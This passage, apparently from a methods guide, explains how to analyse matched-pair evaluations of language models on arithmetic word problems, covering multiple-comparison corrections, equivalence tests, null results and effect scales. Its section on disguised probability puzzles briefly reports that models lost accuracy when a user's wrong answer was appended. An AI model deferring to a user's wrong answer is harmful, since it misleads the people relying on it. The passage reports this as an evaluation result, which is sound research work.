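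Opedal and colleagues report one significant carry result, but no choice of q produces exactly one from these p-values. There are none when q is below 6.9%, six from 6.9%, and seven from 9.9%. The count may come from a different rule. A table in the paper's first version bolds effects with p below 0.01. Only two carry results meet that threshold, both for Llama2-7B, and one of them is in the direction expected from children. The paper's conclusion that models show no general carry effect doesn't depend on the count, since the results significant at 10% go in both directions.

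The choice of family matters even more here than the choice of q. If all 69 tests in the table formed one family, the 42 clear results for wording and comparison problems would take the first ranks and raise the limits for the tests after them. The largest of the seven p-values for carry problems, 0.030, would have rank 49 and a limit of 0.036, so all seven carry results would be significant at 5%.

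The evaluator therefore has to define the families before seeing any p-values. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares how much writing by people and by models varies over time, clearly defines each combination of model and prompt level as a family of 20 tests, one per text feature, with q at 5%. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), a study of people, instead applies the same threshold of 0.05/12 to all eight versions of one analysis, so that adding a family can't make an earlier finding disappear.

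The Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive, can serve as a stricter check. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in how models explain success and failure, bases its claims on the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and also reports Holm-corrected results. Holm first compares the smallest p-value with q/m. For the carry results, the smallest p-value is above q/m at both 5% and 10%, so none is significant under Holm.

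### Tests that share their pairs

All 23 carry tests use the same 500 pairs. If the items with a carry got more awkward numbers by chance than those without one, many models would do worse on them, and many tests would be significant at once. The expected number of false positives stays the same, but most studies would have none and a few would have many. For the same reason, 20 significant wording effects in 23 tests are not 20 independent confirmations.

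Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but it also holds for many kinds of positive dependence. A version that is valid under any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 3.73 for 23 tests. A simulation can instead use the actual dependence between the models. For each pair, a program swaps the "carry" and "no carry" labels with probability 1/2, making the same swap in every model's results. It then recalculates all the p-values. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often seven or more would fall below 0.05 by chance.

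Separate tests can also miss a pattern that several models share. The four smaller Llama2 models were each 4.8 to 7.0 points less accurate on problems with carries when they answered directly. Averaging D over the four models within each pair would replace four tests with one. The average effect is 5.7 points, and its p-value would be about 0.016 even if the models' results were perfectly correlated. But this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new pairs.

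Before the run, the evaluator should write down the moderators, the boundaries of each stratum, the number of pairs in each stratum, and the one or two differences between effects that matter most. The plan should also state whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds, which tests form a family, and which multiple-comparison correction and significance level apply to that family. The evaluator can report any other pattern in the data as a question for the next set of pairs.

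## What studies with matched pairs have found

Opedal and colleagues ran each of their three tests on 23 combinations of model and prompt. Inconsistent wording lowered accuracy in all 23, comparison problems were harder than transfer problems in 22, and carrying made little difference. The models all date from 2023, so the results are out of date, but they are still worth studying because hardly anyone has measured these features in newer models.

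### Wording and problem type

Eleven models answered the 500 pairs of each test both directly and with chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), and GPT-4 Turbo answered only with CoT. The table shows 7 of the 23 combinations of model and prompting method. Each pair of numbers gives the percent accuracy without and with the harder feature. A positive effect means the model did worse on the version that children find harder.

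| Model and prompt | Consistent / inconsistent | Effect | Transfer / comparison | Effect | No carry / carry | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, direct | 24.0 / 16.2 | +7.8 | 45.4 / 26.8 | +18.6 | 95.2 / 96.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 32.2 / 22.8 | +9.4 | 61.0 / 33.4 | +27.6 | 99.6 / 99.4 | +0.2 |
| Llama2-7B, CoT | 16.4 / 6.0 | +10.4 | 18.8 / 13.6 | +5.2 | 33.2 / 38.8 | −5.6 |
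| Llama2-70B Chat, CoT | 82.8 / 61.4 | +21.4 | 99.0 / 76.2 | +22.8 | 97.0 / 95.8 | +1.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, CoT | 85.4 / 71.6 | +13.8 | 98.2 / 83.8 | +14.4 | 97.0 / 94.6 | +2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CoT | 89.2 / 87.8 | +1.4 | 97.0 / 93.0 | +4.0 | 97.8 / 98.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CoT | 90.4 / 72.4 | +18.0 | 99.2 / 91.4 | +7.8 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 0.0 |

The effect of wording was significant in 20 of the 23 combinations and was 1.6 points or less in the other three. On average, inconsistent wording lowered accuracy by 4.7 points when models answered directly and by 19.8 points with chain-of-thought prompting.

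That difference is partly due to the models solving so few of these problems when answering directly that they had little accuracy to lose. Low accuracy doesn't explain all of it, because the odds ratio calculated from the two accuracies was also higher with CoT for 10 of the 11 models. For those 10, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.1 with direct answers and between 2.1 and 5.1 with CoT.

Stronger models were not always less affected. GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest model in the study and still lost 18 points to inconsistent wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 1.4 points, but this is hard to interpret because the same model had corrected the grammar of every problem and may have left the sentences in a form it could process more accurately.

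Accuracy was significantly lower on comparison problems than on transfer problems in 21 of the 23 combinations. The average drop was 12.2 points with direct answers and 16.3 with CoT. The two exceptions were base models with CoT. The effect was not significant for Mixtral 8x7B, and Mistral 7B did better on comparison problems. Each comparison introduces a new person's amount, while the transfers all change the same person's amount, so some of the average effect may come from keeping track of who has what.

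In a further check, Opedal and colleagues asked eight of the open models to reason step by step "as a grade-school child would". All eight, this time including Mistral 7B, had significant effects of wording (9.6 to 38.2 points) and of comparison problems (8.2 to 31.6 points). The two main findings therefore don't depend on a particular CoT prompt. The carry effects remained small, between −4.4 and 4.8 points.

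The other check used eight pairs from a 1995 study of wording with university students. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct solved all eight consistent problems and five of the inconsistent ones, a difference of 37.5 percentage points (p = 0.08). The effect was not significant for any model, but eight pairs are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The study is limited to English problems that follow a few sentence patterns. Opedal and colleagues also had no access to the problems used in the studies of children, so they could compare the direction of each effect with children's results, but not its size.

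### Carries

In the carry test, the 23 effects ranged from −5.6 to 7.0 points and averaged 1.0. Fourteen were positive, seven were negative and two were zero.

These counts include one sign correction to the published table. For Llama2-70B with direct answers, the table gives an effect of 1.0, but the accuracies beside it are 95.2% without a carry and 96.2% with one, so the effect is −1.0. The p-value is 0.38, and the correction doesn't change any conclusion. The other 68 effects in the table match their accuracies.

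Later studies of plain arithmetic suggest that some carries cause errors, but that the presence of a carry does not reliably predict which sums are hard. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes tests of Mistral and Gemma models on five sets of 100 three-digit additions. The models write the hundreds digit first, so they have to anticipate any carry from the columns to its right. They usually got this digit right when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry. In 252 + 163, for example, the tens digits add up to 11, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are.

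The models had trouble when the tens digits added up to 9, because whether the tens carry then depends on the units. This happens in some sums with carries, such as 246 + 155, and in some without, such as 256 + 142, so sorting sums by whether they have a carry puts hard cases in both groups.

An evaluator could test this explanation with matched pairs such as 256 + 142 and 249 + 149. Both sums equal 398, but only the second needs a carry. The tens digits add up to 9 in the first and 8 in the second, so if the explanation is right, these models should do better on the sum with the carry.

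Newer models make a similar mistake in much longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* attributes 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to two causes. One is misalignment, where the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. The other is a carrying error, where the model carries from a column whose digits add up to 9 or fails to carry from one whose digits add up to 10.

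*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares types of addition problems at three stages of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Accuracy was highest (96.8% to 100%) on sums where a carry runs through every column, and lowest (65.6% to 73.8%) on sums that look as if they would produce a long chain of carries but don't. These figures exclude responses that reached the output limit, so they could overstate accuracy on any type of sum that led to long responses.

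For multiplication, by contrast, *Close enough?* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of columns with a carry rose, except for the largest multiplications, where too few problems had no carry. But a multiplication without carries needs small digits, as in 21 × 13, so the size of the digits could explain some of the fall.

None of these studies repeats Opedal and colleagues' carry test. They use bare calculations instead of word problems, and they compare sets of different calculations instead of matched pairs.

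### New numbers and new stories

The experiments by Stolfo and colleagues are older still, with models ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to LLaMA and Alpaca, released in early 2023. Stolfo and colleagues generated 500 pairs of problems for each of 437 templates with two numbers and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested only the largest GPT-3 models on the 307 templates with three numbers, because the other models did too poorly on problems with two numbers.

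They measured each effect in two ways. The first is the share of pairs in which the model's most likely answer changes. The second is the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. Suppose an edit changes the correct answer from g to g′, and let P and P′ be the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The measure is then

½ × [(P(g) − P′(g))/P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′))/P(g′)]

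A good model should have a large effect when the correct answer changes and a small one when it stays the same.

The two measures can give very different results. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the relative change in probability was about 1,000 times larger when new numbers changed the correct answer than when they didn't, but its most likely answer changed almost as often in both cases. The relative change can be very large because it is calculated by dividing by probabilities that may be tiny. If the probability of the new answer rises from 0.01% to 10%, the relative change is 999, but another answer may still be more likely.

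GPT-3 Davinci-003 was the first model in the study to do well at both keeping its answer when the correct answer stayed the same and changing it when the correct answer changed, at least on problems with two numbers. It changed its answer in only 17% of the first kind of pair, and the reported gap of 84% between the two kinds implies that it changed nearly every answer in the second. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the story instead of the numbers, the gap was 76%. On problems with three numbers, the model changed its answer in 87% of pairs where the correct answer stayed the same, up from 17% with two numbers.

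Size alone didn't explain which models did well. The share of changed answers differed between the two kinds of edit by 9.0 points for LLaMA 7B but only 5.2 for GPT-NeoX, a model almost three times as large. For Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, the difference was 9.5 points, hardly better than the original. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that Davinci did better because of its training, but its developer had not published enough detail to check this.

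These results measure the models' consistency, not how much a feature lowered their accuracy. They also apply only to models that had to answer immediately, and a model that writes out its reasoning could react to new numbers very differently.

### Edits meant to make questions harder or easier

Cui and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 models on edited GSM8K questions and 16 models on edited logic questions, such as working out the order of several objects from clues. The last two columns count pairs across all the models, and the changes are calculated from unrounded accuracies.

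| Questions and aim of the edit | Edits | Original | Edited | Change | Right only before | Right only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.7% | −15.3 points | 536 | 170 |
| GSM8K, easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | +32.2 points | 35 | 314 |
| Logic, harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | −23.9 points | 338 | 82 |
| Logic, easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | +28.5 points | 44 | 295 |

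The edits meant to make questions harder lowered accuracy in nearly all models: 14 of the 17 tested on GSM8K and 15 of the 16 tested on logic. The exceptions all solved less than 15% of the original questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. Some of the other changes exceeded 50 percentage points. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat fell from 88.1% to 37.3% on the logic questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 43.1% to 94.1% when GSM8K questions were made easier.

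The GSM8K questions that Cui and colleagues simplified were much harder to begin with than the ones they complicated, so accuracy on them had more room to rise. The results therefore don't show that simplifying a question matters twice as much as complicating one.

A second problem is that the two items in a pair were tested separately. Cui and colleagues ran the edited questions themselves but took the results for the original questions from an earlier collection, RouterEval. Any difference in prompts or scoring would add the same kind of error to both measured effects. For example, if the new setup raised accuracy by 8.5 points on every question, the true effects on GSM8K would be a fall of 23.7 points and a rise of 23.7 points. A uniform shift could not produce both a fall and a rise, so the directions of the effects are fairly reliable, but their sizes are uncertain.

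Faulty answer keys may also exaggerate the benefit of simplifying. If a question's original key was wrong and the edit came with a corrected one, accuracy would have risen even if the simplification had no effect.

Making a question harder often meant adding a calculation, as in the example with the extra shirts, and more calculations mean more chances to fail. The results therefore show that the language model could make questions harder or easier on request, but they are much weaker evidence that the named property was responsible for the change in difficulty.

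The sample is also small. All the edits come from at most 50 questions per dataset, and one property accounts for 25 of the 51 edits that made GSM8K questions easier. The models all have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024, although the study is from October 2026, so it doesn't show how much the same edits would affect a current frontier model.

### Changes in everyday content

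Matched pairs can also show whether details that seem irrelevant affect a model's answers. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and language models on 433 short prompts about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. They had responses from 142 people after exclusions and tested 46 models, 42 of them with open weights.

In one prompt, soup is on a stove and Ali turns the stove on. People and models nearly always chose "warmer" over "colder" to describe what happens to the soup. When the soup was on a table instead, the correct answer was "colder", and both people and models often got it wrong.

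This one-word change affects accuracy in people and models in a similar way, but it also reverses the correct answer. A person or model that only associates stoves with warmth would get the first version right and the second wrong. The pair is good evidence that the first version can be answered correctly without keeping track of where the soup is, but it can't show that tables make such problems harder in general.

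A second set of prompts avoids this difficulty by changing a detail without changing the correct answer. 79% of people correctly answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. Gemma-4-12B, the open model whose answers best matched people's in the main test, was more sensitive to such details than people were. Its results on these prompts correlated with people's accuracy at 0.40.

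The stew result may not be a reasoning error, because accuracy is far below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. If almost everyone chooses the other answer, they probably imagine the scene differently, for instance by assuming that Ali is about to cook the stew. A prompt like this needs its answer key checked before anyone uses it to measure accuracy.

The study has other weaknesses as a source of effect sizes. The one-word pairs were chosen as examples rather than sampled at random, and Studdiford and Lupyan do not average the effect over a defined population of items. Each of the 433 prompts had about 18 human answers, so a human accuracy of around 70% on one prompt has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. For the open models, the main measure was how strongly the model favored the correct answer over the wrong one. This measure can change a lot without changing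 which answer the model favors.

The strongest models were the least like people. DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct answer in 90% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 87%, compared with 71% for people and 61% for Gemma-4-12B. The similarity in errors may therefore be mostly limited to weaker models.

Even so, current models can fail when a familiar problem comes in an unfamiliar form. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight recent models, each with and without CoT, on well-known probability puzzles and disguised versions of them. The models solved nearly all of the originals, apart from one about Simpson's paradox. Performance was more than 20% lower on average on the disguised versions, and the largest drops were among models without CoT.

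Each disguise changes several features of a problem at once, and one disguise also reverses the answer. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors. The host then opens another door, always one without the car, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the disguised version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door with the ordinary sheep, and the contestant should now keep the first door.

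In this version, the contestant should stay. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. Once the host reveals the ordinary sheep, the contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the special sheep as the car. Several models advised switching anyway. They may have repeated the answer to the famous version, as Avena and colleagues suggest, but the new version may also be harder because it requires keeping track of which sheep is which. With so few puzzles, it is hard to separate these explanations.

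Another of their experiments made a smaller change to each problem, adding a wrong answer at the end as if it were the user's opinion. A wrong answer alone lowered performance by 11%, and one with a made-up justification lowered it by 7%. A wrong solution that another model had written lowered it by 34%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 34% would take an accuracy of 60% to about 40%. The experiment had no neutral comment for comparison, but the extra text alone is unlikely to have caused the 34% fall, because performance fell much less in the first two conditions.

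### Whether the effects persist in newer models

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the wording, problem-type or carry tests on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the effects persist in reasoning models.

The original problems would probably be too easy for recent models to show whether the feature changes accuracy. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) tested five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3 and GPT-5, on 287 word problems. The most recent models solved standard problems almost perfectly, including all 20 from PISA, an international school test.

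If a model solves 99% of the inconsistent problems, inconsistent wording can't lower its accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. Detecting a 1-point effect with 80% power would take about 780 pairs, even if every error were on the inconsistent problems. An effect that small would hardly matter to someone using the model for school arithmetic, though it could matter in longer problems, where small failure rates add up.

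A useful replication would therefore need harder items, such as much longer problems. Strohmaier and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that links up to ten GSM8K questions, so that each question depends on the previous answer. GPT-4o solved 97% of the single questions but only 50% of the chains of ten. An evaluator could extend Opedal and colleagues' generator in the same way and compare accuracy on consistently and inconsistently worded long problems.

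Matched pairs can also vary whether the solver has to think about the real situation. Strohmaier and colleagues found that recent models still had weaknesses on problems that require this. In a classic example, someone has four 2.5-meter planks and wants 1-meter planks. Dividing the total length gives ten, but each plank yields only two, so the answer is eight. If the same numbers describe water to be poured into bottles, the answer is ten. The two versions make a good matched pair, although their answers differ.

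Some evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't protect a model from every such feature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on tasks from a graduate economics exam with and without a misleading passage. It compared answers to the same task, so the design is close to a matched-pair test. The passage lowered accuracy, and models that could reason before answering were not protected from the loss.

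Reasoning did affect how the models failed. The misleading passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent across repeated runs. It made models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so asking such a model several times and taking the most common answer would not remove the error.

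## Reading positive, negative and null effects

In Opedal and colleagues' tables, a positive effect means the model was less accurate on the version that children find harder. GPT-4 Turbo has a wording effect of +18 points, so with chain-of-thought prompting, inconsistent wording lowered its average accuracy on problems like those the generator makes. This doesn't show that every problem became harder for the model, or that the model misreads the sentence as a child would. A negative effect means the model was more accurate on the version that children find harder, but it doesn't show that the feature helps the model to reason.

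The sign of an effect can get reversed between the analysis and the published table. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for exam questions on which chatbots do better or worse than students of the same overall ability. They call a chatbot advantage positive, but one of their two methods expresses it as an odds ratio below 1. The two methods' tables give opposite signs for the same chemistry questions. For example, one table shows a chatbot advantage on question 6 and the other a disadvantage. The disadvantage is correct, since the paper reports accuracies of 91.8% for students and 47.9% for chatbots on that question.

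### A negative effect that depended on the prompt

The largest negative effect in Opedal and colleagues' study belongs to the base version of Mistral 7B, which did better on comparison problems than on transfer problems. The model answered the same 500 pairs with three prompts:

| Prompt | Transfer | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 34.0% | 20.4% | +13.6 points |
| "Let's think step by step" | 49.8% | 58.8% | −9.0 points |
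| "Let's think step by step as a grade-school child would" | 48.8% | 26.6% | +22.2 points |

Someone who saw only the middle row could conclude that Mistral 7B, unlike children, does better on comparisons. Adding five words to the prompt reverses that result, and the two effects differ by 31.2 points. The published accuracies and p-value imply that the standard error of this difference is at most about 7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

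The change comes almost entirely from the comparison problems. Asking for a child's reasoning lowered accuracy by 32.2 points on comparison problems but by only 1 point on transfer problems. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B changed similarly, losing 15.6 points on comparison problems and gaining 1.2 on transfer problems.

The accuracies don't show whether this happened because Mistral reasoned differently or because the scoring treated its responses differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing only the rule that extracts the answer raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the responses were identical. To find out which happened with Mistral, an evaluator would have to read its responses to the same comparison problems under both prompts.

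Whatever the cause, the effect depends on both the model and the prompt. Kaplan uses *arm* to mean a model's weights plus everything about how it runs, including the temperature and whether it reasons first. In his experiment with harmful medical advice, the model trained on the 75% mix scored 1.2 points below its control on questions about self-interest with reasoning on, and 30.4 points below with reasoning off.

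Averaging over prompts doesn't solve the problem. Mistral's effects under the three prompts average 8.9 points, but none of them is close to that average. An evaluator who wants to make a general claim about the model has to test several prompts and report how much the effect varies.

### Recovering an interval from a null result

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) searched a psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles. In almost all of these, the researchers had concluded that there was no effect because a test was non-significant.

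Readers can often work out what a null result rules out, even if the paper prints no confidence interval. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, describe the steps. Here they are for Mistral 7B on the carry test with direct answers, where the effect was 0.4 points and the p-value was 0.835:

1. Find the z-value that corresponds to the p-value. A two-sided p-value of 0.835 gives z = 0.208.
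2. Divide the effect by z to get the standard error: 0.4/0.208 = 1.92 points.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors: 0.4 ± 3.8, or about −3.4 to 4.2 points.

Carries could have lowered this model's accuracy by up to 4 points or raised it by up to 3. The effect of 0.4 points is a difference of two pairs out of 500. The p-value implies about 92 discordant pairs, in which the model answered only one of the two items correctly, split roughly 47 to 45.

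Altman and Bland also give a formula for z that works on a pocket calculator. It is less accurate for large p-values, and here it gives an interval of −3.1 to 3.9. Any spreadsheet can calculate the exact value of z.

The method works only with a nonzero effect and an exact p-value. Mixtral 8x7B solved 79.8% of the problems both with and without a carry, with a p-value of 1.000, so the standard error would be zero divided by zero. If a paper reports only "p < 0.001", using 0.001 makes the interval too wide, which errs on the side of caution, but using 0.05 for a result reported only as "not significant" makes the interval too narrow.

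### Equivalence tests

An evaluator who claims that a feature makes no important difference has to specify the smallest difference that would be important, called the *margin*. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out effects larger than the margin in either direction. The usual procedure, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), tests separately whether the effect is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

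For Mistral's carry result and a margin of 5 points, the two test statistics are

(0.4 + 5)/1.92 = 2.8 and (5 − 0.4)/1.92 = 2.4

Both test statistics exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the effect is equivalent to zero within a margin of 5 points. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error.

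Lakens points out that combining this test with the ordinary one gives four possible outcomes. All four occur in Opedal and colleagues' carry test with a margin of 5 points. The intervals below come from the published p-values.

| Model and prompt | Effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, direct | +0.4 | −3.4 to 4.2 | −2.8 to 3.6 | no | yes |
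| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, chain of thought | +2.4 | 0.5 to 4.3 | 0.8 to 4.0 | yes | yes |
| Llama2-7B Chat, direct | +7.0 | 1.5 to 12.5 | 2.4 to 11.6 | yes | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, chain of thought | +3.0 | −1.2 to 7.2 | −0.5 to 6.5 | no | no |

The last row is undetermined, because the data rule out neither zero nor an effect of more than 5 points. A paper that reported only significance would describe the first and last rows the same way. The second row shows the opposite problem, a significant effect that may be too small to matter. This is common in very large studies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that at this size even a trivial effect produces an interval that excludes zero.

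The 5-point margin in this table is only an illustration, chosen long after the results came out. An evaluator has to choose a real margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just outside it. The choice should also be based on the intended use. For researchers without a practical reason to pick a particular margin, Lakens suggests the smallest effect that their study has enough power to examine. That is a poor substitute, because it gives smaller studies wider margins, even though the harm from a 5-point loss doesn't depend on how many pairs were tested.

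If nobody set a margin in advance, the evaluator can still report the smallest margin that the data would support. For Mistral this is 3.6 points, the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures *exclusion bounds*. With them, the evaluator can report what size of effect the data rule out without claiming equivalence. If the bound is larger than an effect that would matter, the result is inconclusive.

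Equivalence often takes more pairs than people expect. Singh compared two compressed versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions, with five runs of each. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but the versions disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. By Singh's formula, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. Even this is too low, because the formula allows for failure on only one side of the margin. With 2,730 questions, the test would succeed about 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%. If the true effect is zero, the number of pairs for 80% power is

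n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m²

where d is the share of discordant pairs and m is the margin. This gives about 3,780 questions for Singh's example. For Mistral's carry test, where d is 0.184, a 3-point margin would take about 1,750 pairs.

Few published claims come close to this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, taken from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None of the claims came with a margin set in advance.

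### Equal scores near 100%

GPT-4 Turbo solved 99.6% of the carry test's problems both with and without a carry. In percentage points, this is the most precise null result in the study, and it would pass an equivalence test with almost any sensible margin. But it provides very little evidence about whether carries are difficult for the model, because the problems were so easy that a difficulty could hardly have lowered accuracy.

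Suppose a carry halves the odds of a correct answer. A model that solves 99.8% of problems without a carry would solve 99.6% of those with one, a difference of one problem in 500. A model that solves 80% without a carry would solve 67% with one. Someone testing the first model would probably report no effect, while someone testing the second would report a 13-point drop, even though the carry halves the odds for both models.

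An equivalence test does not detect when a ceiling effect is hiding a real difference. *Robustness of statistical methods* reports simulations of two groups that really differ. As more scores reached the top of the scale, the measured difference shrank towards zero, its confidence interval narrowed, and the equivalence test (TOST) supported equivalence.

Studies of people have the same difficulty. In *Why do self-referent cues facilitate mathematical word problem-solving?*, accuracy did not differ significantly between problems about the reader and problems about someone else. The researchers attribute this to near-perfect scores, since only 15 of the 53 participants solved less than 90% of the problems. Response times can still reveal a difficulty when scores are this high. In *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*, adults solved 92% of the problems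 but took 1.16 seconds longer when there was a carry.

For a language model, the evaluator can make the numbers longer until accuracy falls well below 100%, or look at the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The 99.6% scores can still support a claim about usefulness. If a company's customers only ever submit problems this easy, the scores show that carries hardly matter to them.

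### Percentage points and odds

The choice of scale can change which of two models seems more affected. Here are two results for transfer and comparison problems with chain-of-thought prompting:

| | Llama2-7B Chat | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on transfer problems | 69.6% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on comparison problems | 40.8% | 91.4% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.9 | 10.8 |
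| Odds ratio | 3.3 | 11.7 |

In percentage points, Llama's effect is almost four times as large. By the odds ratio, GPT-4 Turbo's effect is more than three times as large. (These are ratios of the overall odds, because the discordant counts needed for the matched-pair ratio are not in the published table.)

Both descriptions are correct. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) shows that a treatment effect that is constant across groups on one scale generally varies on another. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* also shows that some interactions disappear when the researcher changes the scale.

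The direction of a single effect is the same on any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order, so both models did worse on comparison problems on all such scales. A difference in sign between two effects, such as Mistral's reversal between prompts, also holds on all of them. So does the ranking of two falls in accuracy when the range of one contains the range of the other. In the wording test, Llama2-13B Chat fell from 67.0% to 28.6% and Mistral 7B Instruct fell from 61.8% to 33.6%. Llama2-13B Chat started higher and ended lower, so its effect is larger on any of these scales. GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 99.2% to 91.4% doesn't overlap with Llama2-7B Chat's, so the ranking of those two depends on the scale.

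Percentage points are the right scale for decisions about a known set of problems, because they show how many more answers will be wrong. The overall difference is also the average of the group differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a feature lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% on easy problems and from 25% to 10% on an equal number of hard ones. The difference is 15 points in each group and overall. The odds ratio is 3 in each group but only 1.8 overall, even though the calculation is correct.

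The odds ratio is more useful for comparing models whose accuracies are far apart, or for predicting an effect on easier or harder problems, but only if it stays about the same as difficulty changes. The evaluator has to check this. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) argues against choosing a measure just because it appears more constant. This seems right, since the choice should depend on what the estimate is for. The ratio of error rates suits a company whose staff correct every failure by hand. With GPT-4 Turbo, they would have nearly 11 times as much work on comparison problems.

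Odds ratios are also unstable when accuracy is near 100%. GPT-4 Turbo failed only four of the 500 transfer problems. Four more failures would have halved its odds ratio, from 11.7 to 5.8, but reduced the accuracy difference only from 7.8 to 7.0 percentage points. For the same reason, fixed labels for the size of an odds ratio can mislead. Zeinfeld and colleagues follow a testing company's guidelines, under which a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and one of 2 or more is large, so a fall in accuracy from 99.8% to 99.6% counts as large.

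### What caused the effect

A matched pair can show that inconsistent wording lowers accuracy without showing why. Opedal and colleagues discuss two explanations for their wording and comparison effects.

They think the more plausible explanation is that the harder kinds of problem are rarer in the training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so as a proxy they counted problems in MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP, three public collections that the models had probably seen in training. Consistent comparisons outnumbered inconsistent ones by 5 to 1. Transfer problems outnumbered comparison problems by 130 to 9, or an estimated 260 to 18. People may write fewer inconsistent problems because they find them awkward, in which case the model's difficulty would come indirectly from a human one.

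The other explanation is that models and people process the text similarly. The wording test follows a 1987 study by the psychologists Lewis and Mayer, who proposed that people mentally rearrange an inconsistent sentence into a consistent one and sometimes make a mistake in doing so. A model might do something comparable.

The existing results don't separate these explanations. If rarity alone determined the effect, the comparison effect would be larger than the wording effect, because the imbalance is greater for comparison. It was larger on average with direct answers (12.2 against 4.7 points), but not with chain-of-thought prompting (16.3 against 19.8). However, 18 comparison problems are a very small sample of the models' training data.

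The missing carry effect doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations either. Under the first, calculations with and without carries would have to be about equally common in the training data, which is hard to check. Under the second, models would resemble people in reading but not in arithmetic. This is possible, because psychologists attribute part of the human carry effect to limited working memory, and models may not have the same kind of limit.

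Changing one of the proposed causes would give better evidence. Researchers could train two small models from scratch on the same stories, one with five consistent problems for every inconsistent one and the other with the ratio reversed. If frequency is the cause, the effect should reverse in the second model, or at least shrink. If inconsistent sentences need an extra step whatever the training data, both models should be less accurate on them. A result in between would suggest that both causes contribute.

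Opedal and colleagues suggest testing features that are hard for children but not for adults. Adults probably wrote most of the training text, so a model that only reflects this text should show little effect from them. Wording and carries are unsuitable for this test because they also affect adults' accuracy.

Wrong answers can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. In the problem about Clara's 23 brushes, a model that sees "6 more" and adds will answer 29 instead of 17. If most errors on inconsistent problems are of this kind, the model is choosing the wrong operation rather than miscalculating. But the errors don't show why, because someone who tries to rearrange the sentence and fails will answer 29, and so will someone who simply adds whenever they see "more".

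Studdiford and Lupyan looked for this kind of evidence inside the models. They first identified which *attention heads*, the components that pass information between words, respond to details such as "painting" or "mountain" and which respond to relations such as "north of". They did this by replacing one head's activity with its activity on an edited prompt and measuring the change in the answer. They then switched off the most sensitive heads of each kind. Without the heads that respond to details, Gemma-4-12B's answers matched people's much less closely. Switching off the heads that respond to relations affected the match less than switching off random heads.

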